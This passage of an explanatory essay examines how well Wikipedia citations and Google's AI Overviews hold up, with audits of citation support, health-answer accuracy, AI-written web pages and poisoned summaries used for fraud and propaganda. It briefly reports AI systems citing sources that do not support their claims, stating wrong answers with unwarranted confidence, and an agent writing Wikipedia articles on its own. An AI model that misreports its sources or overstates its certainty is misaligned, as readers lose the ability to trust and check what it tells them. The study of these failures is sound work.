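The workers had seen only one passage from each source, so they could not have found all of this evidence. But if they had been editors, they might have removed many well-sourced sentences. The 41.3% covers only citations that both SIDE and the workers had already flagged as suspect, so it is not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole.

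SIDE could also miss most bad citations. When the researchers set it strictly enough that about 90% of its flags were correct, it caught only 15% of the bad citations. It may help editors decide where to look first, but the University of Edinburgh noted in *Wikipedia at 24* (2025) that its practical usefulness remained to be seen.

### Experts who know better than the sources

The rule can frustrate people who know a subject well. In *The 'Undue Weight' of Truth on Wikipedia* (2012), the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse described trying to correct the article on the Haymarket bombing of 1886, in which someone threw a bomb at police in Chicago. The article said that prosecutors had offered no evidence linking the defendants to it. He had studied the trial for years and knew from court records that this was wrong.

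Other editors reversed his correction because he had relied on original documents instead of published histories. He tried again after publishing a book on the trial, but they objected that most historians still gave the older account.

Editors defend the rule partly because they have no good way to judge credentials. Most people on the site use pseudonyms, and anyone can claim to be a professor. *Verifiability, and truth*, a page that editors wrote about the policy, argues that the rule makes their work easier because they can leave disputes over truth to trusted third parties. An expert can still publish a correction elsewhere and cite it. The policy also accepts self-published work by established specialists if independent publishers have published their earlier work in the field.

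This defence accepts that Wikipedia will repeat a field's mistakes until the field corrects them. That seems reasonable for an encyclopaedia that amateurs write, since most people who think the published experts are wrong lack Messer-Kruse's expertise. The rule also gives readers a source they can check, which an anonymous professor's word does not.

Levy's objection still partly applies, because deciding which sources are reliable also takes expertise. Wikipedia reduces this problem by having editors debate a type of source once, on a public noticeboard or while drafting a guideline, so that thousands of others can apply the result without repeating the debate.

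### Text written by AI

Language models can write sentences in Wikipedia's style and add footnotes to them. Wiki Education runs courses that bring in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, it reports using Pangram, an AI detector, to check 3,078 articles that course participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, and about half of the staff then spent a month reviewing them.

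The staff expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed this way. The staff did not report the same check on articles that Pangram had passed, so the difference from human writing is uncertain. But a failure rate close to 100% is far above the 26.5% that Walden and colleagues found in biographies.

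*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI models on biomedical research questions, shows the same weakness outside Wikipedia. Almost all of the papers that the three models cited existed, but the test rates only 37.4% of these real citations as fully supporting the claim and another 46.7% as partly supporting it. Checking that a source exists therefore catches few of these errors, although it would have exposed the false cases in *Harber*.

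Some mismatches are obvious to anyone who opens the source. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes AI-written text in an article about a beetle. The text cited real German and French sources that were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. Most of the text that Wiki Education removed looked acceptable until someone read the sources, and cleaning it up took far longer than the newcomers had probably spent on it.

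English Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI-generated text in two steps. A guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), banned only new articles written from scratch by a language model. On 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, they prohibited using the models to create articles. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the ban also covers additions to existing articles. Earlier in March, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles by itself.

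The new guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, still lets editors use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and, under separate rules, to translate. Some people write like chatbots, so style alone does not justify sanctions. Editors must also consider whether the text meets the site's content policies, including verifiability.

Wiki Education likewise treats a flag from Pangram as a reason to check the sources. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes removing flagged text from live articles and asking the newcomer to quote the passage that supports each claim. If they can, the text may return. In many earlier cases, students had insisted the writing was their own, and their instructors discovered the problem only when they tried to find the facts in the sources.

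*Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (Wiki Education, 2026) summarises a panel at which Sage Ross, the organisation's technology chief, explained that editors used to judge how far to trust a newcomer partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. A model can now produce writing with both qualities, so editors have to open more of the sources.

Even that may not be enough if a model also wrote the source. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references and footnotes linked to French-language news sites made up largely of AI-generated text. An editor who follows one of these links may find the exact claim she is checking, and would have to investigate the site itself to learn that the page is not evidence for it.

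## AI summaries and AI-written pages in search results

A search can check an answer only if the pages it finds are independent of that answer, meaning that a mistake in the answer doesn't make the same mistake more likely on those pages. Wikipedia's editors can no longer assume that the news sites they cite are independent in this way, and a layperson who uses Google to check a chatbot can no longer assume it about the pages they find.

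### How one mistake can look like four sources

Suppose the chatbot was wrong, and the antibiotic is dangerous with the statin that the woman's father takes. She types the question into Google and again reads that the combination is safe, both in an AI summary at the top of the results and on two health sites below it. But the owners of both sites used a language model to write their pages, and it made the same mistake as her chatbot because both models had learned from the same outdated text. Google's system then wrote the summary from those two pages. She has now seen the claim four times, but each time it came from that outdated text.

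With the invented numbers used for Goldman's problem, each independent source multiplies the odds by four. If she treats all four sources as independent, she will multiply even odds by 4⁴, or 256, and conclude that the drugs are 99.6% likely to be safe. The correct figure is 80%, because the summary and the two sites add no evidence beyond the chatbot's answer.

Counting the same evidence four times does the most harm if she then opens a drug reference that warns against the combination. Suppose such a warning is 20 times as likely for a dangerous pair as for a safe one. The warning would lower her estimate of the probability that the drugs are safe from 80% to 17% if she had counted the four statements as one, but only to 93% if she had counted them separately. She might then ignore the only source that was right.

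AI sources are rarely exact copies of one another, so their agreement is usually some evidence that they are right. Suppose the summary agrees with the chatbot 95% of the time when the chatbot is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then raises the probability that the chatbot is right from 80% to 86%, while agreement from an independent source would have raised it to 94%.

People can also create this kind of agreement on purpose. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* on FBI allegations that an Oregon man manipulated Google's summaries to make women believe he was a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Anyone who looked him up to check his story would in effect have been checking it against his own claims.

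False news can spread in the same way. The fugitive John Mark Dougan had a network of 167 websites, with names such as the "Boston Times", that published AI-written stories. In 2024 NewsGuard gave ten chatbots 57 prompts about false claims from the network. According to BHRRC, which tracks companies' human rights records, 181 of the 570 replies repeated the claims, 29 of them with a disclaimer.

### How a search summary is made

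Google reports that more than 2 billion people see its AI summaries, called AI Overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery explain in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) that the system retrieves relevant web pages, uses a version of Google's Gemini model to write an answer from them, and attaches links as evidence. It may run several related searches to find the pages, which could be why almost 30% of the sites it cites don't appear on the first page of ordinary results.

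Google showed an AI summary for 13.7% of the 55,393 trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran in March and April 2026. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 84.3% for those starting with "how". Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type whole questions tend to know less about the subject, which would mean that the people least able to judge the summaries see them most often.

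An AI summary can be wrong because the system retrieved poor pages. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a summary that gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The summary linked to a Facebook page that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was inexact about it and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. In another case, the BBC podcast host Thomas Germain wrote a blog post naming himself the winner of an invented hot dog eating championship. A day later, Google's summary listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited his victory.

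An AI summary can also misreport an accurate source. One summary linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

AI summaries sometimes link a sentence to a page that doesn't support it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent asking whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

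Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the system may sometimes write its answer first and then look for pages that match it. If so, the links would be weaker evidence than they seem, because the web contains pages supporting most claims and such a search will often find a match even when the answer is wrong.

### What audits of AI search have found

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu et al., 2023), an early audit of four AI search engines, found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences the engines wrote. It also found that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

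In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A layperson could easily have done this with Google, where pasting in any of the excerpts brought up the original among the top three results. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its replies. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages. Few people use AI search for this task, and companies have since replaced the models.

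Later that year, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union coordinated the research and the BBC led it. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sourcing, and 20% had serious problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other assistants were all below 25%. The journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for readers, which may have made them stricter.

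AI summaries have become more accurate since then, but harder to check. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI company, to test Google's summaries on 4,326 short factual questions, once in October 2025 and again in February 2026 after Google had switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not completely support rose from 37% to 56%. Combining these figures gives:

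| Share of all answers | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Right but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

A person who accepted every summary was therefore better off in February, while someone who accepted only what the links confirmed would have rejected many more correct answers.

Google objects that the test contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder adds that the test's makers chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so summaries probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions. Oumi marked the answers with AI, which can also make mistakes.

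Xu and colleagues tested citation support on a much larger scale, splitting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. For example, one summary stated that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft only loops around the Moon. Most summaries (58%) contained at least one unsupported claim.

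The 11% rate is probably an overestimate for these searches, because Xu and colleagues could not read the videos and social media posts that some summaries cited. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%.

### Summaries of health questions

Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support when they entered 3,610 health questions into Google in September 2026. They estimate that the linked pages supported 56.7% of cited statements, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%, after correcting for errors by the AI that did the checking. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

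The two audits' results differ partly because Xu and colleagues used short trending searches, more than half of them about sport, while the health questions averaged over 40 words and often described a particular patient. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the summary cited. The support rate for the health searches in their sample was 95%, but those searches produced only 74 summaries. A layperson with a detailed question about a relative should therefore expect the links to be less reliable than the 11% suggests.

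Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries against criteria that doctors had written for each health question. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content, which checking the links can't reveal, and 11% were for incorrect statements.

The doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the summaries, and 22.2% of these summaries contained such a claim. One example was advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks when the drug could become toxic within days. However, the summaries included a referral to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of emergency cases.

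A summary's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well its links supported it, and summaries without links scored as well as the others. A reader therefore can't infer from a few correct citations that the rest of the advice is sound. This comparison covers whole summaries, so support may still be useful for judging a single sentence. Summaries for high-risk questions were more likely to have no links (17.6%) than those for low-risk questions (6.4%).

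Whether AI summaries cite better sources than ordinary search results depends on which results they are compared with. Agnoli and colleagues found that summaries cited more commercial health publishers and fewer academic and government sites than appeared in Google's top five results. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in summaries were more credible than the first page of results as a whole, where half of the links led to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. But the top three ordinary results were slightly more credible than the pages cited in summaries, so someone who reads only the first few results doesn't get better sources from a summary.

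### What people do when they see a summary

People rarely open the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let researchers track it.

| Share of visits to a Google results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
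| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Summaries may not have caused these differences, because Google shows them more often for questions and long searches, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, in which summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and people were no more satisfied with their searches.

People can sometimes check an AI summary without clicking on a result. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got a summary saying there were no credible reports of his death. He noticed the mistake without opening anything, because a headline about Hogan's death appeared just below. But few mistakes have a contradicting headline beneath them, and checking whether a summary misrepresents its source requires opening the source.

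Citations also raise trust in an answer among readers who may never open the sources. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that people trusted a chatbot's answers more with one citation than with none, but no more with five than with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so they noticed relevance to some extent. Confident wording is also little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that in tests of Google's AI search by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, right and wrong answers sounded about equally confident.

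### How much of the web AI has written

Estimates of how much new web text comes from AI depend on detection software. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public archive of the web. It classified about half of the articles published from late 2024 onwards as mainly AI-generated. In a companion analysis, Graphite found that only about 14% of the articles ranking in Google's results were mainly AI-generated. Google's ranking therefore seems to keep most AI-written articles away from readers.

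A detector's mistakes matter more when AI text is rare. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of human articles and misses 5% of AI ones. If it flags 14% of search results, the true share x satisfies

0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.14

so x is 10%, and nearly a third of the flagged articles are by people. If the detector flags half of all articles, its two kinds of mistake cancel out and the true share is also half. Real error rates are harder to know, because many people edit what a model writes or use it for only part of a page.

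Even a perfect detector of AI writing couldn't show whether a page provides independent evidence. For example, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises an experiment by NPR, the US public radio network. The website discloses that AI drafted the article and people edited it. The article may be reliable, but a reader who finds both it and NPR's own report still has only one experiment. Similarly, The Star's reprint of the New York Times article adds no independent evidence to the original, although people wrote it.

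The share of AI text on a particular question also matters more than its overall share. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a network of sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in a year, apparently to influence what chatbots write. Those articles are a tiny part of the web, but they could be most of the pages available on an obscure story in a data void.

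### When AI helps people search

A summary can give a layperson words they didn't know to search for, such as the medical name for Lou Gehrig's disease. Even if the summary were wrong about the drug riluzole, searching for that name would still lead to sources independent of the summary.

AI can also correct a question that rests on a false assumption, as NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) shows. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview pointed out the mistake.

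According to Abu-Fadel, chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 replies (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results (15%). The comparison favored the search engines because NPR counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the false story. Students in Pogacar and colleagues' study did badly when most results were wrong, even though two were right.

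AI summaries did worse than the ordinary links overall, though the three search engines differed greatly. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while most of Bing's did not. There were only 15 stories, so a few unusual ones could have changed the results considerably. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) report in an article on new research that Google's summaries also reinforce some conspiracy theories.

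Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for sources outside his own field. He has used them to find articles debunking a conspiracy theory that existed only in Turkish. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, which he says usually improves the answer. His experience is a poor guide to how well most people would do, because he uses these tools to find sources and knows how to judge what he finds.

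### Whether people are right more often with a summary

Researchers have measured people's clicks, trust and satisfaction, but have rarely compared how often laypeople reach the right answer with and without an AI search summary. Bean and colleagues' medical trial compared chatbots with ordinary search, so it did not test the effect of adding a summary to search results.

Si and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Readers of ChatGPT's explanations did better than readers of the Wikipedia paragraphs when ChatGPT was right (87% against 79%) and worse when it was wrong (35% against 54%). If the AI is right on a share *a* of claims, the two groups do equally well when

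87a + 35(1 − a) = 79a + 54(1 − a)

which gives a = 70%. Above that, the explanation is the better aid. For an AI that is right 91% of the time, as Google's summaries were in Oumi's second test, readers of the explanation would score 82% and readers of the paragraphs 77%. This assumes that people would treat a search summary like one of ChatGPT's explanations, and that the paragraphs would help as much on other questions.

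The 91% estimate applies to someone searching for an answer, but the woman checking her chatbot already has one and needs to know how often a summary is right when the chatbot is wrong. That figure is probably lower, because models often get the same questions wrong. Researchers could measure it by collecting questions that chatbots answered wrongly, searching for each one and counting how often the summary repeats the mistake.
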